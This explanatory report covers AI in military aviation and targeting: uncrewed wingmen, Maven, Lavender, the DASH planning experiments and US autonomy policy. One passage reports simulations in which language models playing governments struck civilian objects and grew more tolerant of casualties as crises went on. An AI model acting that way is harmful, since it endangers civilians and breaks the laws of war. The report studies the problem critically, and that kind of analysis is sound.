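In 2025, European companies tested AI on a task closer to modern air combat. Between 28 May and 3 June, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter three times with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. According to Saab, the pilot handed control to Centaur, which manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range and signalled when to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

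At long range, a pilot has to decide when to approach, when to shoot and when to turn away from an incoming missile, often minutes before finding out whether the choice was right. Rewards therefore arrive later than in a gunfight, and information about the opponent is usually worse. Saab and Helsing were promoting products, and three flights are too few to establish how reliable Centaur is. The flights do show one way to divide the work, with the agent flying the aircraft and suggesting when to fire, and the person on board deciding whether to shoot.

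### Giving orders to an uncrewed wingman

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered uncrewed wingmen. The first models are Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. The pilot of a nearby fighter is supposed to command them without steering them.

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a wingman to guard the north side of a formation.

1. The pilot selects the wingman on a cockpit display and orders it to patrol an area.
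2. A data link carries the order. The Air Force expects F-22 pilots to use the Intra-Flight Data Link, which resists jamming, according to NextGenDefense.
3. Mission autonomy, the software that interprets tactical orders, chooses a route, speed and height, and decides where to point the sensors.
4. The flight-control computer moves the control surfaces to follow that route, much as it does for a pilot's stick in an F-16.
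5. The wingman reports its position, its condition and any aircraft it has detected. The pilot changes the order if necessary.

An uncrewed wingman receives explicit orders, whereas the Pilot's Associate was designed to infer what its pilot wanted. Explicit orders avoid wrong guesses about the pilot's intentions, but giving them takes up the pilot's attention.

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in this way. ExecutiveGov reported that the pilot sent broad instructions and the wingman's software determined how to carry them out, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time. According to Airforce Technology, the Air Force did not specify the manoeuvres or tasks, or give details of the autonomy software. It is therefore unclear how much the software had to decide, since the announcement would fit both an order to patrol an area and a much more demanding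 order to intercept an approaching fighter.

Whether the pilot is in the loop or on it depends on the function. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* describes the pilot in an earlier Lockheed Martin demonstration as "on the loop". That label is fair for manoeuvring, but Air Force policy puts a person in the loop for weapons.

### When the link fails

An enemy will try to jam the data link, and terrain or a damaged antenna can also break it. Older remotely piloted aircraft usually follow a stored plan when they lose the link. They fly to a set point, circle while they try to reconnect, and go home if they cannot. A wingman that did this in a fight could leave the pilot it supports unprotected or turn across the path of another aircraft. Mission autonomy allows other responses, such as finishing the last order or rejoining the formation at a safe distance, but somebody has to choose among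 them before take-off.

A lost link is a harder problem when the wingman is armed. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons required that semi-autonomous systems on uncrewed platforms be unable to pick new targets themselves after losing communications, but it did not stop them from attacking targets a person had already approved. Suppose a pilot approves a shot at a bomber, and the wingman needs 20 seconds to reach a firing position. The link fails after five seconds. When an airliner appears behind the bomber ten seconds later, the pilot can no longer cancel the shot.

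Designers could make every approval lapse when the link fails, but an enemy could then prevent the shot by jamming the link. This gives commanders a reason to prefer approvals that survive a lost link. The rule that a human decides on every weapon release does not settle whether approvals should lapse.

### Production contracts and missile tests

In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force bought the mission autonomy software separately, an approach the service calls "software sold separately". The Air Force can therefore update or replace the software without buying a new aircraft, but each update may change how a familiar wingman behaves, the problem Lou and colleagues raised.

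The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready uncrewed aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all. For fiscal 2027, it requested $996.5 million to buy them and $1.37 billion for further research and development, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026).

The programme has moved quickly. Anduril received its production contract less than eight months after the YFQ-44A first flew on 31 October 2025. The contract came a month before the aircraft fired its first missile and four months before the F-22 test. General Atomics had to halt its test flights for a month after a crash in the Californian desert, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026). The Air Force has in effect decided that the airframes are ready and that it can work out the teaming while the factories build them.

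*Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026) is the Air Force's own account of the July 2026 missile firing. A YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 AMRAAM, a medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert at a digital target rather than a real aircraft. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that the missile was inert.

The Air Force stated that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. It did not say who authorised this shot. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice-president, said that the company's software found the target, an operator ordered the engagement and the aircraft fired. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that the operator was on the ground. If so, no fighter pilot in flight approved the shot.

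General Dale White, who oversees the programme, described the result differently in the same Air Force account, saying that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This could mean that a person approves each shot and the computer handles the launch, or that a pilot sets conditions in advance and the aircraft fires when a target meets them, as Aegis does in its Auto-Special mode. The Air Force's stated rule supports the first reading, but the second arrangement would be easier for a pilot managing several wingmen.

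Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported on 1 December that the YFQ-42A had followed with its own AIM-120 shot, also at a digital target. It was the first CCA to fire from an internal weapons bay. Both tests show that the aircraft can launch a missile on command, but not whether their sensors would correctly identify a real target, because the targets were digital.

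### How many wingmen one pilot can direct

A plan to pair 1,000 CCA with 500 crewed fighters implies two wingmen for each pilot. Whether a pilot can manage two depends on how long each order takes and how long the wingman can then operate alone. In the early 2000s, the robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich gave the maximum number of robots one person can handle as N/I + 1, where I is the time the person spends on one robot and N is the time it can then work without attention.

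The following figures are invented. In the right-hand column, the pilot spends half the time flying the fighter and watching for threats.

| | Time per order | Time until the next order | Wingmen with full attention | Wingmen with half attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the way to the fight | 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 6 | 3 |
| In the fight | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a pilot who can comfortably lead two wingmen towards the enemy has time for only one once combat begins. The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that wingmen need the pilot one at a time. In combat, two may need an answer within the same few seconds, so one has to wait.

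Experiments differ widely on how many uncrewed systems one person can control. The British trials of 2016 put the limit at four or five undemanding systems. In simulations by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, naval personnel redirecting cruise missiles in flight coped with 12 but did markedly worse with 16. Those operators had no aircraft of their own to fly, and a cruise missile on course needs little attention. In 2025 the Air Force Research Laboratory announced a test closer to the CCA plan, in which the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A drones during an air combat exercise. The test shows that a pilot can control two drones, but a demonstration is weaker evidence than a measurement of how well the pilots flew and fought while doing so.

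The controls can raise or lower the limit. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics vice-president admitted it is very hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. A second test in February 2026 replaced this arrangement with software running on the F-22 itself. Better controls let a pilot give each order faster, and better autonomy means the drone needs orders less often. But a pilot who leaves a wingman alone for longer is likely to know less about what it is doing when it requests permission to fire.

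### Australia's Ghost Bat

Australia has tested the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed wingman built by Boeing. In December 2025 an MQ-28 destroyed a real target drone with an AIM-120 missile, seven months before the American shot, which was aimed at a digital target. Turkey's Kizilelma had fired an air-to-air missile in late November.

According to Boeing, three aircraft shared the work in the Australian test. A crewed F/A-18F fighter flew with the MQ-28, found the target and passed on its position. An operator aboard an E-7A, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft from a distance, supervised the MQ-28 and authorised the shot. The MQ-28 moved into position and fired.

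Because the E-7A operator approved the wingman's attack, the fighter crew did not have to do so while flying their own aircraft. The operator sat at a console with a wide radar picture and had more time to check for friendly or civilian aircraft. However, the attack depended on links among three aircraft, and the operator was further from the fight. A planned test against a cooperative target drone cannot show how this arrangement would work under jamming, although the sensors did have to find a physical target.

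### From flying to commanding

In 2020, DARPA described its aim as moving the pilot "from single platform operator to mission commander", in the words of Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). The wingman tests partly show this shift. The F-22 pilot in October 2026 told another aircraft what to do and left the manoeuvres to software, much as a flight leader does with a human wingman.

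But in DARPA's original plan, AI would also fly the commander's own aircraft and handle the dogfighting. The CCA programme puts the AI in the uncrewed aircraft, so the pilot of a single-seat F-22 has to command them while also flying, watching for missiles and staying in formation.

The second job also needs different skills. Pilots learn to judge manoeuvres by flying them, so an experienced F-22 pilot can tell when a wingman is badly placed. But an agent trained on millions of simulated moments may choose something no pilot would, as Heron's did with its head-on attacks, and the commander has to decide quickly whether it is a mistake or a good idea. Commanders should therefore train on the agent's odd and faulty choices, as Hawley advised for Patriot crews.

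The commander may not be a fighter pilot. Air Force Materiel Command reported in August 2026 that the service had evaluated portable ground stations for commanding CCA. An operator on the ground has no aircraft to fly and is in less danger, so could probably supervise more wingmen than an F-22 pilot can. But the operator would depend entirely on the data link and would see only what the aircraft sent back.

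## AI in headquarters and targeting, 2017 to 2026

Headquarters staff, like officers who command uncrewed aircraft from a ground station, decide what to do from information on a screen. Since 2017 the US military has been adding AI to the systems that provide this information. The software finds possible targets, suggests weapons for them and drafts plans, and an officer makes the decision.

### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

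In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel on Robert Work's Third Offset team, proposed having AI look at the footage first. Kraus (2026) recounts what followed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. One of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed Work, who approved Project Maven in April 2017.

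By the end of that year Maven's algorithms were labelling drone video in Somalia, but the special operations troops who received them found them useless and disconnected them. The troops later found some uses. During one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Still, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Such a detector can still be useful if someone has time to discard the false alarms.

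Google, an early partner, left the project after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built most of what became the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that displays detections alongside other intelligence. In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find what it called "points of interest" and passed their locations to the Ukrainians. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

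Maven had by then moved from helping people watch video to helping them choose what to attack. A false detection, which in 2017 wasted an analyst's time, could now send a rocket to the wrong place. The software also spread quickly. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and in March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent programme with its own budget line. US forces also used it in the 2026 war with Iran.

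### How a target moves through Maven

Suppose a corps is looking for rocket launchers near a front line. The table follows one of them through the system.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds a shape in a satellite image, labels it a launcher and draws a yellow box round it | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
| Fusion | Puts the detection on a map with drone video, radar and intercepted signals | An analyst judges whether the reports describe the same vehicle |
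| Target nomination | Opens a record for the target and passes it along | Officers decide whether it is a lawful target and how urgent it is |
| Weapon pairing | Ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | An officer picks one |
| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |

After approval, Maven sends the artillery's own computer the target's details and the order to fire (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). The gun or rocket crew fires, and analysts examine new images to see what it hit.

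Much of the time saved comes from not having to retype data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor estimated that before such software, people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Licklider recorded a figure of 85 per cent for himself in 1957. Both men were arguing for machines that would fix the problem.

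Some approvals remain slow on purpose. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* lists as an achievement that the corps completed its review of sensitive targets within two hours during an exercise. The exercise ended with live rocket fire in Nevada and a B-52 dropping bombs in North Carolina.

A person acts at all five steps, so Maven keeps people in the loop by any ordinary definition. But the commander at the last step has only the record from the earlier steps. If an analyst hurriedly confirms an object wrongly identified as a launcher, the commander sees a confirmed launcher with a weapon already matched to it. One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Christopher Donahue, who led the corps during the early support for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and expected all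 of this to be automated eventually.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises. Troops in these exercises practise the whole targeting cycle, starting with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets.

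Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used roughly 20.

The apparent hundredfold saving in labour comes from comparing an exercise with a war. In 2003 the enemy was real, the intelligence was confused and a mistake could kill allied troops. The study was about how the corps developed the software, and Probasco thought it inappropriate to publish the details of a system in use, so readers cannot check what "matched" means. The 20 also had outside help. At least 21 companies contributed to the software, and engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, updating it in 90-day cycles. The figure is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of work in gathering and passing on information, but readers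 can infer very little from it about how often the targets were right.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, against 84 per cent for the corps's analysts. In one way this is a good starting point for a team. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people added most when they were better than the machine, because they could tell when to overrule it. Soldiers in the corps did overrule it, at times switching algorithms off. When they noticed that changing weather made one algorithm less accurate, they had the developers improve it.

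Overruling takes time, however, and Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. Twenty people doing nothing else would have 72 seconds for each decision, or 36 seconds if two of them had to look at every target.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious public claims about hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Israel's Gospel and Lavender among the decision-support systems that armies have adopted. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender deals with people.

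In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender, an AI system, scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. By their account, the army let officers rely on the list after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

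The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements. It has been more open about the Gospel, and said on its website in 2023 that the system helped it produce targets quickly.

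If the officers' account is accurate, checking that a target was male could hardly have caught the errors they described, because a man whom the software had wrongly linked to Hamas would still pass. An error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, although being marked did not necessarily mean being attacked.

The short reviews would also have been partly a choice. Twenty officers working eight-hour shifts could have spent ten minutes on each of 37,000 names and finished in about 39 days. Some targets would have moved by then, but the war lasted far longer. An army that spent 20 seconds on each name probably wanted more strikes per day than careful checking would allow.

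The claim and the denial are more compatible than they first appear. A database that combines intelligence and gives each person a score can work as a target list if officers treat a high score as sufficient reason to target someone. A rule requiring independent examination does not prove that individual officers carried it out, and outsiders have no logs showing how long reviews lasted or how often officers rejected a name. The 10 per cent figure comes from an unpublished internal check and depends on how the checkers defined membership of Hamas. Several officers described the same practice, which is evidence that it existed, but interviews with six people cannot show how common it was or how many of the people on the list Israel attacked because of their score.

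### The three DASH experiments of 2025

After a headquarters chooses a target, it has to decide how to deal with it. The US Air Force has tested AI on this step in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), with three rounds in Las Vegas in 2025. In each round, companies and a military software team built small programs in about two weeks, and officers who direct air battles tried them in simulated fights.

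| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Make battle-management decisions faster | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Build a complete course of action |
| Operators | US and Canadian | US Air Force | US, Canadian and British |
| Development teams | Industry and Air Force | Six from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military |
| People alone | No figures announced | Accuracy about the same as the software's | About 19 minutes, 48% viable |
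| Software | No figures announced | Under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options | Best tool under one minute, 97% viable |

The first round, in April, mainly tested the method. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025), Colonel Christopher Cannon said the round showed that machines could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality".

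DASH 2, in August, had a narrower task and a clearer comparison. Developers first watched crews work without software, then built tools and compared crews with and without them on speed, quantity and quality (Henley, 2025, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*). The task is harder than choosing a single weapon. Captain Steven Mohan, who took part, gave an example of needing one weapon on one aircraft, another on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link to connect them. He called finding all of these together "a very slow process" (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*).

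The software made its recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Henley adds that in one case a single change to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The higher figure is a calculation, as nobody had yet fixed the tool, but it suggests how much a tool's accuracy can depend on one setting.

In DASH 3 the teams had to produce whole plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, surveillance, cyber support and attacks on air defences. According to the Air Force's account on DVIDS, the software took less than a minute to weigh risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, while people took around 19 minutes. Assessors judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable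 and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

On those figures, people spent about 40 minutes on each plan that would work, and the software spent about one. But the comparison favours the software in several ways. It compares the best tool with people's typical performance, and the average tool may have done much worse. War on the Rocks reports that the winning tool's vendor had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted written material into usable data before the software was given the problem. In a war, somebody would have to do that work, and it could easily take longer than 19 minutes. The simulation could not properly include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. They said they saw no hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. All the results come from the Air Force, which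 sponsored the experiment and wants to buy such tools.

Ohlund said the software was up to 90 per cent faster, but cutting 19 minutes to less than one is a reduction of about 95 per cent. He may have been comparing different tools or problems.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Her description is compatible with a score of 97 per cent, because a plan can be workable and still leave out something that an experienced officer would want. The time an officer spends finishing the plan should therefore be included in the total. If checking and completing a plan takes five minutes, the whole job takes about six and the saving is large, but if it takes 18 minutes, there is no saving.

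The published results for DASH 3 compare software with people. For teaming, it would be more useful to compare people using the software with the software alone. The pooled experiments suggest that, with a gap as wide as 97 to 48, officers who edited the plans might make them worse on average, but Nguyen's comments suggest that officers might improve them. The Air Force could settle this by scoring the plans again after officers had edited them.

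The Air Force held further rounds in 2026. In May, an experiment called MASH combined tools from earlier rounds (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). Ohlund noted in the same article that air battle managers have no authority to order space or cyber operations, so a plan generated in seconds may still have to wait for someone elsewhere to approve part of it. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026), he said that "initial trends" matched the earlier successes but that analysts were still working on the data. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another round, reported in September, in which a Space Force officer led the crew. Competing programs ran on government-owned software so that the Air Force could change supplier more easily.

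### Who reads 300 options?

The Air Force presented the number of solutions generated in DASH 2 as a success, but that number is also a problem. Collins wrote that two vendors' systems generated over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, which could mean 3,000 each. Henley, writing for the Air Force wing involved, states that two vendors "each produced more than 6,000", and this report uses her figure.

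Each vendor's tool therefore offered about 300 options per problem. At ten seconds per option, an officer would need 50 minutes to read the options for one problem and nearly 17 hours for all 20. No crew will spend that long, so an officer will read only the first few options in the software's ranking and never see the rest.

The quality of the first five options then matters far more than the quality of the whole list. If 70 per cent of the options are valid and the ranking is no better than chance at putting valid ones first, all five will be valid only 17 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent are valid, this rises to 59 per cent. A good ranking would do much better than either, but the published accuracy figures do not measure the ranking.

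The ranking also contains judgements about risk. Imagine that the software gives each option one penalty point for every minute until the strike and one for every percentage point of risk to the aircrew, then ranks the lowest total first. Option A takes 6 minutes at 8 per cent risk and scores 14. Option B takes 11 minutes at 2 per cent risk and scores 13, so it ranks first. If a programmer doubles the penalty for time, A scores 20 and B scores 24, and the more dangerous plan ranks first although nothing about the battle has changed. The programmer has decided how much risk to the aircrew is acceptable to save a minute, which is the sort of decision that commanders are supposed to make.

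Collins reports that the tools ranked options according to the situation and the commander's intent, usually with reasons. The reasons help an officer understand why the first option came first, but the officer could still miss a better one ranked 40th.

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that asking a person to approve only the final step comes too late, because the software's earlier choices have already narrowed what the person can decide. Requiring approval at every step, they argue, would lose the speed gained by using the software. They want commanders to build their priorities and limits into the software beforehand. In the example above, the commander would set the penalty for time. The commander is the right person to make that decision, but someone setting the penalty in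 the morning cannot foresee every situation in which it will apply. Annett and Giordano sketch their idea mathematically but do not test it.

Ohlund argues that generating many options keeps alternatives available as the battle changes. If the refuelling aircraft turns back, the software can search its 300 options for those that don't need it, even if nobody has read them. This is a good reason to generate 300 options, but it doesn't show that the officer has more choice, since the officer still sees only five. The officer would have more to choose from if the display showed five very different options, including one the software had ranked low, instead of the top five, which may be small variations on one plan.

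### Language models and agents

Most of the software described so far recognises objects or solves scheduling problems. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, add the ability to work with text. According to CSIS, an officer can ask Maven a question in ordinary language, load documents into it and receive a summary or a proposed course of action. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that the models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. An unnamed official told her that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but nobody has published the measurements behind these figures.

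In March 2025 the Pentagon awarded Thunderforge, a planning project, to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The system is meant to draft operational plans and test them in automated wargames. Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can carry out a series of actions without a new prompt for each one. The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. War on the Rocks describes it as continuously scanning intelligence and operational systems and turning what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets.

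A system like Agent Network selects what in the incoming reports deserves a commander's attention and raises questions about it, whereas in Licklider's partnership the person asked the questions. This is useful when the software flags something everyone else has missed. But a commander who answers a stream of good questions from the software may stop asking other questions, and people are poor at noticing what an automated aid leaves out.

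The models also differ in what they recommend. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes 90 simulated crises in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or LLaMA 3.1 played the countries involved and chose their actions over several turns. The study counted how often each model chose to strike civilian objects and estimated the civilian casualties from each strike.

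All three models breached the principle of distinction by attacking civilian objects, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also became more tolerant of harm as a crisis went on, with the average casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A year earlier, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had found that all five language models they tested in a similar simulation tended to escalate.

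These results don't predict how a military system would behave. Drinkall tested general-purpose models that are now old, without military training data or a lawyer reviewing their choices, and he says his aim was to demonstrate a way of testing. The models also acted as governments, a much bigger role than drafting options for a staff. His most useful finding is probably the difference between models, since it means the choice of supplier affects how much civilian harm the recommendations risk. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Claude has powered Maven's language features, but in a contract dispute in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. When a model is replaced, officers who had learned how it tends to err would have to learn the new model's errors.

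There is less evidence on how officers perform when working with a language model. In a Brazilian study, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant that answers questions from military manuals and runs on a laptop with no internet connection. On a multiple-choice test of ten questions about electromagnetic waves and antennas, it scored 8, the same as four air force image analysts. It took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts averaged 26.5. The test was too small to establish much, and the analysts have not yet tried working with the assistant, which Dantas and colleagues plan to test next.

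### Smaller staffs

If software can do in one minute what takes planners 19 minutes, a headquarters might need fewer planners. The argument for a smaller staff is more about surviving an attack than saving on salaries, because drones and long-range missiles can find and hit a large command post. A small one has fewer vehicles and radios for an enemy to detect, and can move more quickly.

A War on the Rocks article proposes cutting the part of a headquarters that produces information and mostly keeping the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. A staff section spends many hours maintaining what the US Army calls a running estimate, a continuously updated view of, for example, the supply situation. Much of this work is collecting figures and making slides. Software could do most of it, leaving experienced officers to question the result. The article suggests trying this in one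 headquarters first.

Better software could bring larger gains in air planning. The United States plans its air strikes in a 72-hour cycle, because each target needs a suitable weapon, an aircraft that can carry it, a qualified crew, an escort and midair refueling. Planners fix the target list 36 hours before flying starts, since a late addition forces changes throughout the schedule. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that one of them saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated during the 2003 invasion of Iraq by having to wait three or four days to hit targets that had become urgent. They think that software like that used by parcel companies could cut the time needed to assign aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few.

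They do not think the software is the hard part. A scheduling program might find two F-35s and two pilots for a strike but have no data on whether either pilot is qualified to fire the missile, because the squadron keeps that information in its own files. Speeding up one step also puts pressure on the next. An artillery unit that finds targets much faster will run out of shells much sooner, and staff still plan its resupply with spreadsheets, emails and calls.

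Cutting staff removes spare capacity that headquarters use when things go wrong. Suppose software halves the work of 12 planners and the commander keeps six. If the enemy then jams the network, those six must do the work of 12, and they are out of practice because they have spent months correcting machine-made plans. Bainbridge made the same argument about factory operators. The problem gets worse over time. Today's senior planners can spot a weak plan because they wrote many when they were junior. If software writes the first drafts from now on, it is unclear how the next generation will learn to judge them.

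An enemy can also try to deceive the software. Dummy tanks and false radio signals have long fooled intelligence staffs, but a small staff that relies on a single automated picture has fewer chances to catch the deception than a large one, whose members may disagree about what they are seeing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that leaders who have seen how fast the software works may underestimate how many people and how much time are needed for the judgements it leaves to humans.

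Smaller staffs are still possible. A headquarters could plan by hand one day a week and compare the results with the software's, which would keep the staff in practice and show where the software makes mistakes. An offline assistant like the Brazilian one would help when the network fails. Both measures take some of the time and money that the cuts were meant to save, so a commander under pressure to economise will be tempted to drop them.

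### China's reasons for AI command aids

Doubt about their own officers gives China's armed forces another reason to want such software. Since about 2015 the official military press has repeatedly used the phrase "five incapables" to say that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, traced this and similar slogans through Chinese military newspapers in 2019. China last fought a major war in 1979, so almost none of its serving officers have commanded in one.

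Command aids are supposed to help with four of the five failings, and War on the Rocks says that Chinese procurement documents partly justify the software as a way to compensate for weak officers. The slogans are meant to push officers to train harder, so they may exaggerate the problem. Even so, an army that repeats them for years has an obvious motive to buy such software.

Elsa Kania, an American scholar of the Chinese military, found in 2017 that its strategists had paid close attention when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Some of them concluded that AI could devise strategies beyond human ability and that future battles might move too fast for people to follow. China's 2019 defence white paper was more cautious. It described war as evolving towards "informationised" forms, which depend on networks and data, with intelligent warfare on the horizon.

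In 2024 Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese experts also worried about poor military data, unreliable systems and whether commanders would trust them. Software trained on exercises will lack combat data, just as the officers lack combat experience. If officers really cannot judge a situation, they are also badly placed to notice when the software is wrong about it. In the pooled experiments, people who performed worse than the machine lowered its accuracy when they worked with it. A Chinese commander who believed both the slogans and the software's test scores would therefore have some reason to take officers out of the decision altogether.

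## US rules on human judgment and the 2026 war with Iran

American policy does not forbid commanders to take people out of the decision. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in its *Defense Primer* (2026) that there is no ban on weapons that choose their own targets, though news reports have often described the directive as one. The service also reported that US officials have said they may have to develop these weapons if rivals do.

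### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of the directive, classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon itself selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | Usual label | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon engages only those | In the loop | No |
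| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can step in and stop it | On the loop | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Out of the loop | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

These categories have changed little since 2012. The original definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", as quoted at the time by FAS, a Washington research group. The 2023 text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article, described the core of the policy as unchanged.

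In all three categories, the people who order an attack or operate the weapon must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. For example, a commander could send a weapon to circle over a ten-kilometre square of desert for an hour and attack any air-defence radar that switches on. Nobody approves each attack, but the commander has judged that the radars in that square are hostile, that civilians are unlikely to be near them and that this will stay true for the hour. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to hunt radars on its own since the early 1990s.

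The US government has said that the "appropriate" level of human judgment is deliberately flexible because it differs between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. This is reasonable, since a crew facing a salvo of missiles cannot deliberate as long as a staff planning a strike on a bunker. But it also means that an official who wants to reject a weapon because it leaves too little to human judgment cannot cite a required minimum.

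Other parts of the directive are easier to test. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for new instructions. Its display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Testers must try it against an enemy who adapts. These rules would have helped the Patriot officer in 2003 who ordered launchers to "ready" without realising the batteries were in automatic mode.

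Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. If engineers later change the algorithms or the intended targets substantially, the weapon goes through both reviews again. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need, and Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver.

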